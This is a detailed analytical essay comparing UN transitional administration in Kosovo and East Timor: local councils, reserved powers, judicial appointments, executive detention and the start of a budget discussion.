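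Qerimi is more worried about how long the administration will last. The Council did not mention statehood in resolution 1244, and Kosovo's leaders declared independence nine years later. Resolution 2803 does mention a path to Palestinian self-determination and statehood, but that path opens only after reforms and reconstruction have reached certain benchmarks, some of which depend on outside governments. He therefore thinks the risk of indefinite administration may be higher in Gaza than it was in Kosovo.

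## How local people were consulted

Both administrators set up a series of councils through which local people could take part in government, and in 2001 voters in each territory elected an assembly. The membership of these bodies changed a good deal over that time, but the administrator kept the legal power to refuse almost anything they decided.

| Body | Started | Members | Who chose them | Effect of their votes on the administrator |
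|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo Transitional Council | July 1999 | 12, later about 35 | UNMIK | advice only |
| Interim Administrative Council, Kosovo | January 2000 | 4 from Kosovo, 4 from UNMIK | the administrator | he could reject a three-quarters vote, with written reasons |
| Assembly of Kosovo | November 2001 | 120 | voters | its laws took effect only when he promulgated them |
| National Consultative Council, East Timor | December 1999 | 11 East Timorese, 4 from UNTAET | the administrator | advice only |
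| Cabinet, East Timor | July 2000 | 4 East Timorese, 4 from UNTAET | the administrator | none without his approval |
| National Council, East Timor | July 2000 | 33 East Timorese, later 36 | the administrator | he approved drafts at his "sole discretion" |
| Constituent Assembly, East Timor | August 2001 | 88 | voters | it wrote the constitution, but he kept the power to make other laws |
| Council of Ministers, East Timor | September 2001 | East Timorese only | the administrator, after consulting elected representatives | none without his approval |

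### Kosovo, from an advisory council to an elected assembly

Vieira de Mello created the Kosovo Transitional Council during his few weeks as acting administrator, and it first met in mid-July 1999, as Kouchner took over. It had eight Albanian seats, two Serb seats, and one each for a Bosniak and a Turk. Two of the Albanian members had rival claims to lead Kosovo. Ibrahim Rugova headed the Democratic League of Kosovo, a pacifist party that had kept some Albanian-language schooling and health care going under Serbian rule. Hashim Thaçi led the KLA, which regarded itself as the winner of the war. The council could only advise. *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (Lemay-Hebert 2011), which compares how the UN established its authority in the two territories, reports that the council had serious logistical problems and eventually lost its usefulness.

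A bigger difficulty was that Rugova and Thaçi each had his own government outside the council. On 15 December 1999 Kouchner reached an agreement with them and a third Albanian leader, Rexhep Qosja. The three would give up their titles and dissolve their institutions by 31 January 2000, and in return they would help run Kosovo through a joint administrative structure. The Interim Administrative Council, which resembled a cabinet, headed this structure. The regulation UNMIK issued on 14 January 2000 listed the "Provisional Government of Kosovo" and the "Presidency of the Republic of Kosovo" among the bodies that had to dissolve. It also made the pace of power-sharing depend on Kouchner's assessment of how fast these bodies were dissolving.

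The council had three Albanian members, one Serb and four of Kouchner's deputies. Kouchner presided without a vote. If the members agreed unanimously, or by three quarters of those voting, he had to accept the decision unless he explained in writing within seven days why he would not. If they did neither, he decided. With all eight voting, three quarters meant six votes, so the four local members needed at least two of his deputies, and the Serb member could not block a decision alone.

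The lower levels worked in much the same way. UNMIK listed fourteen departments, each with one local and one UNMIK co-head, and when the two disagreed, one of Kouchner's deputies decided. This arrangement did not cover the police. In each municipality, an UNMIK official appointed both the board that ran services and the council that advised it.

The duty to give written reasons was still a check that none of the councils in East Timor had, though it is doubtful that it mattered in practice. Local members often complained that UNMIK took the real decisions without their knowledge. David Marshall, who had monitored the legal system for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and Shelley Inglis described a similar pattern in a separate forum on legislation, where UNMIK supplied draft regulations as "a token gesture". Lemay-Hebert quotes both complaints and accepts them. They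 may be slightly overstated in the case of the Interim Administrative Council, which spent several weeks on the local government regulation before endorsing it.

Kosovo's voters elected municipal assemblies on 28 October 2000. On 15 May 2001 Hans Haekkerup, Kouchner's successor, signed UNMIK's *Constitutional Framework for Provisional Self-Government in Kosovo* (2001), and voters elected the Assembly on 17 November. Parties shared 100 of its 120 seats in proportion to their votes. The other 20 were reserved for minorities: ten for Serbs, four for Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians, three for Bosniaks, two for Turks and one for the Gorani. Minority parties could also win some of the 100 open seats. The Assembly elected a president and a government, which it could also replace, and could pass laws in nineteen fields, including education, health, transport and trade.

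Haekkerup kept a longer list for the administrator. These reserved powers have twenty-six entries, lettered (a) to (z). They covered:

- dissolving the Assembly and calling new elections
- the final word on the budget
- monetary policy and customs
- the police
- the appointment and removal of judges
- foreign relations
- public property
- the protection of minorities

The administrator could also amend the Framework on his own initiative. Even in the nineteen fields the Assembly controlled, a law took effect only when he promulgated it. The Framework set no deadline for promulgation and did not require him to explain a refusal, so in this respect the elected Assembly had less protection than the appointed council of 2000.

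The Framework's protection for minorities also depended on the administrator in the end. Six Assembly members could claim, within 48 hours of a vote, that a law damaged the vital interests of their community. The Assembly's presidency then looked for a compromise, and if it found none, a three-person panel, whose chair the administrator had picked, made a recommendation. But the Assembly could reject the compromise or the recommendation and keep the law as it stood. After that, the only protection left in the legislative process was the administrator's power to refuse to promulgate the law.

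When the Assembly tried to amend the Framework by itself in 2003 and 2004, UNMIK rejected the changes. Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who had led an independent commission on Kosovo, wrote that Kosovars would have "the illusion of self-rule rather than the reality".

Lemay-Hebert links this lack of power to UNMIK's falling popularity. The polls he cites show satisfaction with UNMIK falling from 63.8 per cent in September and October 2002 to 20.7 per cent in early 2004. The timing does not fit this explanation very well, because the reserved powers were already in force at the time of the 2002 poll, almost a year after the Assembly election. The stagnating economy, which he also mentions, and Kosovo's unsettled status probably account for much of the fall.

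### East Timor's first council

Vieira de Mello created the National Consultative Council on 2 December 1999, five days after his first regulation. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/2* (1999) gave seven seats to the National Council of Timorese Resistance (CNRT), the alliance of pro-independence groups under Xanana Gusmão. Other political groups got three seats and the Catholic Church got one. Vieira de Mello chaired the council and picked three more members from his staff.

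East Timorese members had eleven of the fifteen seats, enough to outvote the other four, but the regulation did not provide for voting. Members were to "strive to reach consensus", and if they failed, the administrator decided. Vieira de Mello seems to have intended this. He compared the body to a cabinet that would debate and agree on texts for him to sign, and said "we will avoid voting", according to a report in APSN (1999), a regional news archive.

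José Ramos-Horta, who had spent years abroad campaigning for independence, turned down a seat, saying he had been powerless outside the territory long enough and did not want "to be powerless inside Timor". Gusmão recalled that members were there to rubber-stamp Vieira de Mello's regulations so that the UN could claim to be consulting. Both politicians had an interest in gaining power, but Peter Galbraith, a senior UNTAET official, gave a similar account. He recalled that the East Timorese thought they had little choice but to ratify what they were given, because they understood that refusing would cost them money.

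### The village councils and Chopra's resignation

Outside Dili, people had even less access to the UN government. Chopra, as head of district administration, counted 174 professional staff in Dili in January 2000 and 17 across the thirteen districts. When more staff arrived, he wrote, senior officials kept them in Dili to strengthen the circle around the administrator. District officials also had little authority to make decisions.

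The CNRT was already present in the villages. It had begun to organise village elections in late October 1999 and had appointed representatives at every level, often working with traditional chiefs. One leaked UNTAET report, from the Liquiçá district, described the CNRT as well coordinated, efficient and trusted by most of the population, and another, from Ermera, called its part in distributing aid extremely important. Both recommended that UNTAET take over this work. The Ermera report's reason was that people should see UNTAET as "the administrative authority".

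The World Bank, which administered a trust fund for reconstruction, wanted villagers to elect councils that would decide how to spend development grants. Senior UNTAET officials resisted, because elected councils with their own money would not answer to the district administrators. UNTAET agreed after some delay. It signed a grant agreement for a community empowerment and local government project on 21 February 2000, and on 10 March Vieira de Mello issued UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/13* (2000), which set up village and sub-district councils for "the disbursement of funds for development activities", in the words of its title. Judging by that title, the councils were to handle grants and not govern the villages, which may have made them easier for UNTAET to accept.

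Chopra resigned on 6 March. He complained that the UN had no meaningful timetable for transferring power to the East Timorese, and he accused senior staff of "Stalinist" and "colonialist" practices. He was a party to the dispute over who should control the districts, but thirteen district administrators, who were still in their posts and had more to lose than he did, then signed a protest note criticising autocratic decisions by a few senior officials.

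### The protests of 2000 and what changed

East Timorese leaders complained publicly in 2000. In March, some CNRT members called for civil disobedience and talked of declaring independence unilaterally. In May, Ramos-Horta asked Kofi Annan to replace every district administrator with a local leader by August and to set a date for the UN's departure. The leaders objected mainly to their lack of power, but reconstruction was also slow, and people could see how much the UN spent on itself. Vieira de Mello conceded part of this to the Security Council in June. *Timor administrator de Mello criticizes UN rigidity* (2000), by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, reports that he contrasted a mission that could cost $692 million with a budget for East Timor of little more than $59 million.

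Vieira de Mello had already begun to change course. He sent about half a dozen trusted staff on a two-day retreat to redesign the mission, and they proposed governing jointly with the East Timorese. He recalled in *SRSG's speech/ Radio UNTAET interview on new Cabinet* (Vieira de Mello, 2000) that a conference in Tibar responded enthusiastically when he presented the idea. On 14 July he signed two regulations that set up a cabinet and replaced the fifteen-member council with a larger one. UNTAET also began to recruit thousands of East Timorese civil servants and appointed some as middle managers. International staff worked under local superiors for the first time in the UN's history, and some disliked it.

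The new National Council had no UN members. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/24* (2000) kept seven seats for the CNRT and three for other parties, and added one for each of the thirteen districts. Religious communities had three seats, and women's groups, students, NGOs, professionals, farmers, business and labour had one each. Vieira de Mello still appointed every member, after consulting the groups. The council elected its own speaker, met in public, and could propose or amend regulations and summon cabinet members for questioning. It was also supposed to hold at least one public hearing on each proposed regulation.

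The draft regulation had called East Timor's National Council the "National Legislative Council". The outgoing council agreed to drop "Legislative", and UNTAET's *Regulation on National Council Approved* (2000) explained that the change would emphasise the new body's consultative nature.

The hearings do seem to have given outsiders some influence. In February 2001 parties and NGOs commented on a draft law on party registration, arguing that it should be part of a wider set of electoral rules. According to Green Left, an Australian left-wing newspaper, UNTAET then merged the draft into its regulation on electing a Constituent Assembly. It presented the combined text to the National Council on 2 March, and Vieira de Mello signed the regulation on 16 March. Two weeks was a short time for a law that would shape the future parliament. The Assembly could make itself the legislature through the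 constitution it drafted, and the same newspaper later reported complaints from election monitors, NGOs and many parties that voters had not understood this.

The July reforms did not end the protests. In October 2000 Gusmão accused the UN of reducing the East Timorese to observers who gave their consent. In December the four East Timorese cabinet members threatened to resign, and in a letter they called themselves "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic". A UN spokeswoman replied that the concerns were legitimate.

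A larger change came with the election of 30 August 2001, in which voters chose the 88 members of the Constituent Assembly. Fretilin, the party that had led the early resistance to Indonesia, won a majority. Vieira de Mello then replaced the mixed cabinet with a Council of Ministers made up entirely of East Timorese. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/28* (2001) transferred the power to chair its meetings and cast the deciding vote from him to the chief minister, Mari Alkatiri. Vieira de Mello still appointed the ministers, and their decisions had no effect without his approval.

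The UN administrator in East Timor deferred to the elected Assembly more than the law required. In January 2002 he said that only the Assembly could decide whether to hold new legislative elections. In March, after the Assembly had finished its work on the constitution, he wanted it to keep working until independence. He put the necessary amendment to a vote of its members instead of simply signing it. According to UNTAET (2002), 68 voted for it and the other 20 were absent.

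### The "empty shell" argument

Lemay-Hebert attributes much of this to the idea that the territories were an "empty shell", a phrase UN officials used for Kosovo and Annan used for East Timor. Hansjörg Strohmeyer, a UN legal adviser in both places, explained that violence had stripped them of their administrative and executive structures almost overnight. Lemay-Hebert argues that officials slid from there to assuming that nobody local had authority. On that view, the UN had to bring everything in and needed full governmental powers to do so. The administrators then gave seats to a few leaders in order to look open, and left most other people out.

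A good deal of evidence suggests that both territories already had institutions of their own. In Kosovo, Rugova's unofficial Republic of Kosova had existed since 1991. In East Timor, a World Bank mission estimated that only 20 to 25 per cent of civil servants had left, which suggests that the administration had collapsed less completely than UN officials described. Village chiefs kept their authority and continued to settle disputes, and in a 2003 survey 84 per cent of respondents found the local system of justice easier to understand than the courts. The UN Development Programme had warned in 1999 that East Timor was not a blank territory and that its people would have little patience with a fourth foreign administration in sixty years, but the warning apparently was never considered.

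Lemay-Hebert shows convincingly that the UN sidelined existing institutions, but he is less convincing about why. The officials who wrote the Ermera and Liquiçá reports had seen a working organisation, which one of them praised warmly, but they still wanted to replace it. Kouchner knew enough about Kosovo's rival governments to name two of them in a regulation and set a date for them to close. The wish for a single recognised authority explains both cases better than a failure to notice existing institutions. Officials may have used the idea of an "empty shell" more to justify their decisions than to describe what they found.

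In Kosovo there were fairly good reasons to want a single authority. The KLA and Rugova each claimed to speak for the Albanians, the Yugoslav government maintained its own institutions in the north, and some Albanian groups were attacking Serbs. Nobody had held an election to settle who represented whom, and the claims of armed groups were a poor substitute for one. When elections came, Rugova's party beat the party Thaçi had formed from the KLA's political wing. If UNMIK had recognised Thaçi's provisional government in the summer of 1999, it would have handed Kosovo to the side that later lost, and left Serbs under leaders whose former fighters many of them feared. Lemay-Hebert himself concedes that there were good arguments for ignoring the parallel structures.

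The UN had fewer reasons of this kind in East Timor. The CNRT had wide support and no armed rival inside the territory after the militias had left. But no election had tested that support, since the vote of August 1999 was on independence and not on who should govern. Annan reported in July 2000 that East Timor had had no history of open and democratic political activity when UNTAET arrived, and that the CNRT's member parties had since become active along with new ones (United Nations 2000). The alliance might well have split once it was in office. Traditional justice, which Lemay-Hebert thinks the UN should have taken more seriously, also conflicted with some basic rights, particularly those of women.

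UNTAET's planners seem to have started from the Kosovo plan rather than from East Timor's circumstances. One member of the team recalled instructions to "reconfigure it to fit East Timor". Lakhdar Brahimi, the Algerian diplomat, declined UN approaches to lead each mission and remarked that he knew nothing about either territory except that they were not the same place. The planners therefore gave East Timor, which was fairly united, a form of government best justified by Kosovo's divisions.

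Caution about unelected leaders is also a reason to hold elections early, at least locally, where a mistake would do less harm. Kosovo held its first municipal elections 16 months into UN rule and its first Assembly election after 29 months. East Timor waited 22 months for a national vote. Some delay was unavoidable while refugees were returning and there was no voter register, but the CNRT held some kind of village elections within weeks.

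The reserved powers raise a similar problem. Concern for the minorities justifies the first power on Haekkerup's list, to protect them, and probably his control of the police. It does little to explain why he also needed control of the civil registry or the railways.

### Local "ownership" and the mixed cabinet

Chesterman thinks that when the UN spoke of local "ownership", it usually meant a feeling of ownership rather than control, and sometimes not even a say in political questions. He accepts that an administrator may have to consult people without letting them decide, as long as nobody pretends that this gives them control. Once local people do receive a power, he thinks they should be able to use it, subject only to the rule of law.

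UNTAET formed a mixed cabinet in East Timor in July 2000. UNTAET's *First Meeting of Transitional Cabinet* (2000) announced that East Timorese leaders were taking part for the first time as "equal partners" in governing their country. They held four of the eight posts, with responsibility for internal administration, infrastructure, the economy and social affairs. But UNTAET kept finance, justice, police and political affairs, so the East Timorese ministers depended on a UN official for their budgets.

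The cabinet was split evenly between four East Timorese and four UN officials, but Vieira de Mello had the final say. Under UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/23* (2000), he broke ties, and even a unanimous decision had no effect until he approved it. Cabinet members were accountable to him, and he could change the cabinet's composition at his discretion. The regulation also treated every adopted decision as endorsed by all members, so an East Timorese minister who lost a vote was bound by the result. Vieira de Mello saw an advantage in sharing responsibility this way, saying that the UN had been a "punching bag" and that its East Timorese partners would now "share the blows".

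The phrase "equal partners" was therefore false, and Chesterman is right that the difference between the UN's language and its rules mattered. But the deception was only partial, because the regulation stated the administrator's veto in two short sentences that any minister could read, and Vieira de Mello had publicly described his job as "benevolent despotism". People who heard the announcements but never saw the law were the most likely to be misled.

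João Carrascalão, one of the four ministers, said in December that they had no support staff or proper working conditions, and that foreigners constantly interfered in the running of their departments, even though the ministers had executive authority on paper. These problems, rather than the veto, were the ministers' main complaint. More candour about who was in charge would not have solved them, so the complaint fits Chesterman's point about usable power better than his point about honest language.

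In the last eight months of UN rule in East Timor, East Timorese ministers ran the departments and chaired their own meetings, while the UN kept a veto and provided the troops. Chesterman's claim that real local control would make a transitional administration unnecessary therefore seems too simple. The four ministers seem to have wanted something close to this arrangement in December 2000, and their successors got it nine months later, after an election.

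## Courts, policing and detention

Both administrators needed judges quickly because soldiers were already arresting people. KFOR detained more than 200 people in its first two weeks in Kosovo, many on suspicion of murder, arson or war crimes, but it had no mandate to try them. The Australian-led force in East Timor ran a detention centre with its own procedure. A military lawyer gave each detainee a hearing within 24 hours, and other military lawyers reviewed any longer detention. That force could not convict or sentence anyone either.

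Strohmeyer, in *Collapse and Reconstruction of a Judicial System*, argues that UN police cannot meaningfully enforce the law without working courts and prisons. The early months of both missions support him. The violence had left every prison in East Timor unusable, so the UN had to limit arrests. Its police sometimes released people suspected of serious crimes to make room for returning militia members suspected of atrocities. Donors were reluctant to pay for new prisons. In Kosovo, the courts had to deal with 3,734 arrests in the first eight months of 2000.

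### Finding judges

Only 30 of the 756 judges and prosecutors in Kosovo under Serbian rule had been Albanian, and many of the others had fled. On 28 June 1999 Vieira de Mello, then acting administrator, set up a council of seven lawyers to recommend candidates for these posts. It had two Albanians, a Serb, a Bosniak and three foreigners. KLA representatives and others objected to one of the Albanians because of his part in trials of Albanian leaders after the strikes of 1989. The Serb lost his flat within days, left for Serbia and was threatened with death if he came back.

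Two days after creating the council, Vieira de Mello appointed nine judges and prosecutors, five of them Albanian, three Serb and one Turkish. They travelled around the province as mobile courts, and some brought their own typewriters. By mid-July they had heard the cases of 249 detainees and released 112. Albanians complained that too many of the appointees were Serbs, but their share soon fell. In *No Exit Without Judiciary*, a law review article on the Kosovo courts, Day counts 42 Albanians and seven Serbs appointed by September. All seven Serbs eventually resigned.

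East Timor had no experienced judges, since Indonesia had never appointed an East Timorese lawyer as a judge or prosecutor. UN officials looked for lawyers by word of mouth, and the Australian-led force dropped leaflets from aircraft asking anyone with legal qualifications to come forward. A week later they had found seventeen people, who held their first meetings sitting on the ground because looters had taken the furniture. More than 60 applied within two months. On 7 January 2000 Vieira de Mello swore in eight judges and two prosecutors in the burnt-out courthouse in Dili. The appointees had received one week of compulsory training, and a few had worked in law firms or legal aid. UNTAET planned to give them experienced foreign mentors but struggled to recruit enough.

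A five-member commission interviewed the East Timorese candidates. Three of its members were East Timorese, including the bishop who chaired it. Strohmeyer stresses that in both Kosovo and East Timor the local members could overrule the foreigners, which he thinks gave people a sense of ownership over the new courts. But the commissions could only recommend candidates, and each territory's UN administrator made the appointments.

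Strohmeyer gives three reasons for starting with local judges. The UN could not quickly find enough foreign lawyers who spoke English, knew civil law (the continental European tradition behind both territories' legal systems) and could stay for long. Foreigners would also have needed translations of every law, file and hearing. And after years of exclusion, people in both places expected to see their own judges. These reasons were sensible, but they did not address the risk that new judges might be biased or frightened, which turned out to be the larger problem in Kosovo.

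### The dispute over which law applied in Kosovo

Kouchner's first regulation largely kept the law that had applied in Kosovo in March 1999. The UN did this to avoid a legal vacuum and because local lawyers had trained in Yugoslav law. But Albanians regarded the Yugoslav criminal code as one of the main tools Serbia had used to repress them.

The risk was foreseeable. According to Day, the US Justice Department asked UNMIK in mid-July how it would define the applicable law and how it would win Kosovars' support. Kouchner signed the regulation later that month, which left little time for an answer.

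Many Albanian judges and prosecutors applied the law of 1989 instead. Others resigned, and Albanian politicians threatened to stop cooperating with the UN. The dispute also delayed legal training, because there was no agreement on which law to teach. Four months into the mission, the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, an American organisation, found that UNMIK had appointed 57 judges and prosecutors but had not established the rule of law. It also reported that the new courts were releasing an unusually high share of suspects, many of whom were widely considered dangerous.

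On 12 December Kouchner gave way and issued a regulation restoring the law in force on 22 March 1989, the day before constitutional changes gave Serbia control of Kosovo's police and courts. He backdated the change, so the judges who had defied his July regulation had legally been right, and any who had followed it had applied the wrong law.

Strohmeyer considers the Albanian demand mainly political, since the older laws were no more democratic than the ones they replaced. That is probably true of their content, but a criminal court also needs judges willing to apply its law. Kouchner had the power to dismiss every judge who refused, but he had almost nobody to replace them with, and this shortage of lawyers limited him more than any legal rule did.

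The reversal did not solve a harder technical problem. In both territories judges had to read the old codes alongside international human rights standards, drop whatever conflicted with them and work out a replacement. Strohmeyer gives the example of a rule that allowed detention for twenty days or more without a hearing. An inexperienced judge could see fairly easily that this was too long, but the human rights treaties set no exact limit to replace it. Both missions eventually had to review the main criminal laws themselves and rewrite parts of them.

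### International judges in Kosovo

Albanian judges also treated defendants differently according to ethnicity. Day, relying on William O'Neill's book on Kosovo, reports that courts often released Albanians whom police or KFOR had caught in the act, while Serbs and Roma stayed in detention on minor charges and weak evidence. By January 2000 the UN and the OSCE had attributed the bias to resentment after a decade of discrimination, pressure from the judges' own communities, and threats of violence.

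The OSCE monitored 77 of the 116 trials that district courts completed between February and July 2000. Across the 116 trials, courts convicted 140 defendants and acquitted 29, a conviction rate of 83 per cent. That rate combines Serb and Albanian defendants, so it cannot show bias by itself. The pattern of detentions and releases is better evidence of bias, though it comes largely from observers' accounts of individual cases.

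Kouchner responded in stages. In February 2000 a group of Albanians hijacked an Italian charity's ambulance in Mitrovica, a divided town in the north, and the local court released the suspects almost at once even though there were eyewitnesses. He then issued a regulation that allowed him to appoint international judges and prosecutors, but only in the Mitrovica district. In April Serb and other minority detainees went on hunger strike over the release of an Albanian accused of throwing a grenade into a crowd, and over delays in their own cases. On 27 May he extended the scheme to all five districts.

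International judges were still a minority on each panel, and there was only one on the Supreme Court, so local judges could outvote them in the most important cases. On 15 December Kouchner issued Regulation 2000/64, which allowed panels with an international majority. Either side in a case could ask for such a panel, and UNMIK's justice department could propose one, but the administrator decided. Early in 2001 another regulation required local prosecutors who dropped a case to notify an international prosecutor, who could resume it.

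Within about ten months, foreign judges went from having no role to potentially controlling any sensitive criminal trial. Many local judges objected that this created a parallel justice system, and some refused to sit on the new panels. Serbs whom the earlier courts had convicted were left with those verdicts.

Day thinks the UN should instead have started with an international judiciary and handed over cases as local judges gained experience. This would probably have been fairer to the first defendants. But the UN would have needed a group of foreign judges ready to bring in by June 1999, and Strohmeyer's account of recruitment suggests that this was not possible. Day's plan would need a standing pool of judges and a model criminal code, both of which he recommends for future missions.

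Local legal professionals had no part in designing the programme of international judges, but a study by the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ, 2006) reports that they agreed the judges had been necessary. The study also finds that the UNMIK executive's wide discretion over judicial matters made the courts seem less independent.

### East Timor's special panels for serious crimes

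In East Timor, Vieira de Mello created special panels in the Dili district court on 6 June 2000. They had exclusive power to try genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture, as well as murder and sexual offences committed in 1999 before UNTAET existed. An ordinary panel had two foreign judges and one East Timorese judge, so the foreigners had a majority from the start.

In East Timor, the type of crime determined whether a case went to a special panel, while in Kosovo the administrator decided case by case. East Timor's arrangement seems clearly better, because a defendant could tell from the regulation which court would hear the charge, and Vieira de Mello could not use case-by-case decisions to send a particular suspect to particular judges.

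The panels mostly tried East Timorese militia members for the violence around the 1999 ballot. In the best-known trial of the UNTAET period, judges convicted members of a militia from the Los Palos area of crimes against humanity, including the murder of a group of church workers. Prosecutors also charged an Indonesian special forces officer in that case, but he was in Indonesia and did not stand trial in Dili.

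Most of the senior suspects avoided trial because Indonesia would not hand over its officers and the administrator's powers, nearly unlimited inside East Timor, ended at the border. After independence the UN-backed prosecutors charged General Wiranto, who had commanded Indonesia's armed forces in 1999. He never appeared before the panels, and East Timor's new leaders, who wanted good relations with Jakarta, did not press for his arrest. Local men who had carried out killings went to prison, while the officers accused of arming and directing them remained free.

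Only the Security Council could have put real pressure on Indonesia, and it did not create an international tribunal for East Timor as it had for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The special panels were a reasonable way to try the suspects the UN could arrest, but a poor substitute for a court with authority over Indonesia.

### Detention by executive order

In Kosovo the administrator sometimes kept people in custody after judges had ordered their release. Day describes the case of Shaban Beqiri and Xhemal Sejdiu, whom UNMIK detained for another nine months after a Kosovo judge had freed them, although UNMIK's own rules left detention to the judges.

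The case of Afrim Zeqiri, an Albanian suspected of killing a Serb boy in the village of Cernica, attracted more attention. According to Day, an international judge released him and Kosovo's Supreme Court also ordered his release at one stage, but KFOR's commander detained him. *Kosovo* (2002), an article from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, attributes his detention, by then 18 months long, to an executive order from the administrator. Both accounts may be right if KFOR held him first and the administrator's orders came later.

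The clearest example began in February 2001, when a remote-controlled bomb destroyed a bus that had just entered Kosovo from the Serbian city of Niš under KFOR escort. The bomb killed eleven Serbs, one of them a two-year-old girl. In March soldiers and police arrested several Albanians, and four remained in custody: Florim Ejupi, Avdi Behluli, Çelë Gashi and Jusuf Veliu. A court found enough evidence to keep holding Ejupi. The judges and Hans Haekkerup, the administrator, disagreed about the other three.

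| Date in 2001 | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | three international judges | release Behluli, Gashi and Veliu for lack of evidence |
| 28 March | Haekkerup | detain them for 30 days; he later issued six more orders |
| 25 August | Haekkerup, as lawmaker | create a commission to review such detentions |
| 21 September | three commissioners whom Haekkerup had chosen | the detention may continue, until 19 December |
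| 18 December | Supreme Court of Kosovo | its ruling leads to the men's release |

None of the three men had been indicted in that time. UNMIK moved them to Camp Bondsteel, a large American base, from which Ejupi escaped in May. Instead of the administrator's order, detainees in this position received a letter that quoted parts of it but did not state the reason for the detention, the alleged crime or how to challenge the detention. When UNMIK moved two of the men back to ordinary prisons in July, their lawyers could not visit at first, because visits needed a court's permission and the court no longer had authority over the detention. Tomë Gashi, a lawyer for the detainees, followed the advice of the district court and the prison director and sent his appeals to Haekkerup, who had ordered the detention.

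### The justification and the objections

UNMIK never published a full explanation of when an administrator could detain people. The closest it came was a letter from the administrator to Kofi Annan in January 2001, which the OSCE quoted that October. The letter set three conditions: the case was strong enough to warrant executive action, releasing the suspect would threaten public security, and there was reason to believe that officials involved would manipulate the case if the administrator did nothing.

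The third condition made some sense when local judges faced threats and ethnic pressure. The bus case does not seem to have met it, because the three judges who ordered the release were foreigners working under UNMIK's scheme for protecting sensitive cases from that pressure. The first condition was also in doubt, since those judges had just found the evidence too weak.

An UNMIK spokesperson also justified the detentions by saying that governments may limit human rights in an emergency. The European Convention on Human Rights allows this only if a government publicly declares the emergency, states which rights it is limiting and goes no further than necessary. The OSCE found that UNMIK had met none of these conditions. Annan had told the Security Council on 13 March, two weeks before Haekkerup's first order in the bus case, that the emergency phase in Kosovo was largely over. The OSCE added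 that even in an emergency a detainee keeps the right to have a court review the detention.

The best argument for Haekkerup is that the judges who ordered the release may have seen less evidence than he had. The commission said that informants had supplied the evidence in confidence and that disclosing it in court would put them at risk. IWPR reported that some people in Kosovo also argued that a state facing powerful organised crime needed extraordinary powers. But secret evidence is a reason to change how courts hear evidence, and it does not explain why the administrator should judge that evidence himself. A draft criminal code then in preparation would have let courts use secret evidence and protect informants.

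In a June 2001 report, the Ombudsperson, whose office handled human rights complaints, largely agreed with the OSCE that these detentions violated the European Convention. Haekkerup then created the commission, which UNMIK described as an "independent judicial review". The Ombudsperson rejected that description in a second report in September. Haekkerup had used his power as lawmaker to replace a regular court, whose independence nobody had questioned, with a body largely under his control.

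The regulation's one improvement was to state for the first time the grounds on which executive detention could continue. These were reasonable suspicion of a crime together with a risk of flight, interference with evidence or further offences, which are ordinary grounds for holding a suspect before trial. The commissioners, who had access to evidence that the defence could not see or challenge, were therefore deciding a question that the judges had already decided in March. Day says they met only once and calls the commission largely a public relations exercise.

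After the Supreme Court's decision, the OSCE's *Review of the Criminal Justice System* concluded that there had never been enough evidence and that Haekkerup had held the men while investigators looked for it. The outcome fits that conclusion but does not quite prove it, since the intelligence may have been sound but unusable in court. Serbs were alarmed that Kosovo now had no suspects in custody for its worst ethnic crime since KFOR's arrival. Rada Trajković, a Kosovo Serb leader, nevertheless said it was better to release 99 guilty people than to imprison one innocent person.

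Executive orders accounted for only a small share of detentions without a judge. In September 2001 the OSCE knew of three people in custody on the administrator's orders and four others who had recently been held that way, while KFOR was holding about 100 on its commander's authority. Most of these cases arose from the fighting in Macedonia and southern Serbia that summer. KFOR said it could not show its intelligence to judges without NATO clearance, and that the courts would not impose sentences long enough to deter offenders. By the end of February 2002 it was holding one person. The OSCE pointed out that the UN's troops in East Timor had kept order without claiming the power to detain people in this way.

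### What the judges depended on

Separation of powers means, at a minimum, that a government must obey a court's ruling and cannot punish the judge who made it. In the bus case Haekkerup openly disobeyed a court's ruling. The way judges in Kosovo kept their jobs also left them open to punishment for their rulings.

International judges usually had six-month contracts, which UNMIK's justice department and ultimately the administrator renewed. One vacancy notice described the work as "under the overall supervision" of the administrator's deputy for police and justice. Local judges had one-year terms until 2002, when UNMIK announced that it would appoint them for as long as the mission lasted. At the end of January 2002, some still did not know whether UNMIK had renewed their appointments, and some found out from the media.

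The justice department also chose which international judges would hear a case. The ordinary courts assigned cases by serial number, so nobody could pick a judge for a defendant. If a defendant accused an international judge of bias, the department's director appointed another international judge to rule on the accusation, under a procedure that UNMIK had never written into law. A council set up in 2001 could investigate misconduct by local judges, but it could only recommend dismissal to the administrator. No disciplinary body covered international judges, so refusing to renew their contracts was the only sanction.

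The OSCE objected that a defendant could not rule out that the department chose judges to suit the government, though it did not accuse the department of doing so. It cited a 1997 ruling in which Norway's Supreme Court held that temporary judges without secure tenure could not decide cases involving the state. This is a strict standard for a territory with so few lawyers. The judges in the bus case showed that people on short contracts could rule against the administrator. But their ruling had no practical effect for almost nine months, and later judges in Kosovo had to decide cases knowing that the same could happen to theirs.

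The OSCE recommended assigning cases at random, giving the disciplinary council the final decision on dismissals and having it consider contract renewals. Each of these sensible changes would have made it harder to influence a judge quietly, but an administrator could still have detained someone by order, because he could amend or repeal any regulation that protected the courts. Only the Security Council could have provided reliable protection, and it had given him his powers without saying what he must do when a judge ruled against him.

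## Public money, property and natural resources

The administrators also controlled public money, state property and, in East Timor, a claim to oil and gas under the sea. Selling a factory or dividing an oil field binds later governments for decades, while a wasteful budget does most of its damage within a year or two. Under the Hague Regulations, military occupiers may use public land and buildings and take the income, but must preserve the capital. Kondoch holds that occupation law did not bind UNTAET, and the Security Council set no rule on public property in either resolution.

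### East Timor's two budgets

UNTAET had two separate budgets. The larger paid for the mission, including its soldiers, police, UN staff and aircraft, and the smaller paid for the East Timorese administration. The administration's roughly 11,000 local employees earned an average of $123 a month, according to *Funding East Timor's Reconstruction* (2001), a bulletin from La'o Hamutuk, a Dili institute that monitored the aid effort. The mission's totals below come from a United Nations financial report (2002), and most other details come from La'o Hamutuk.

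| July 2000 to June 2001 | The UNTAET mission | The East Timorese administration |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $563 million approved, $527.6 million spent | about $60 million |
| Who paid | all UN member states, as an obligation | donors, by choice; local taxes and duties; Timor Sea revenue |
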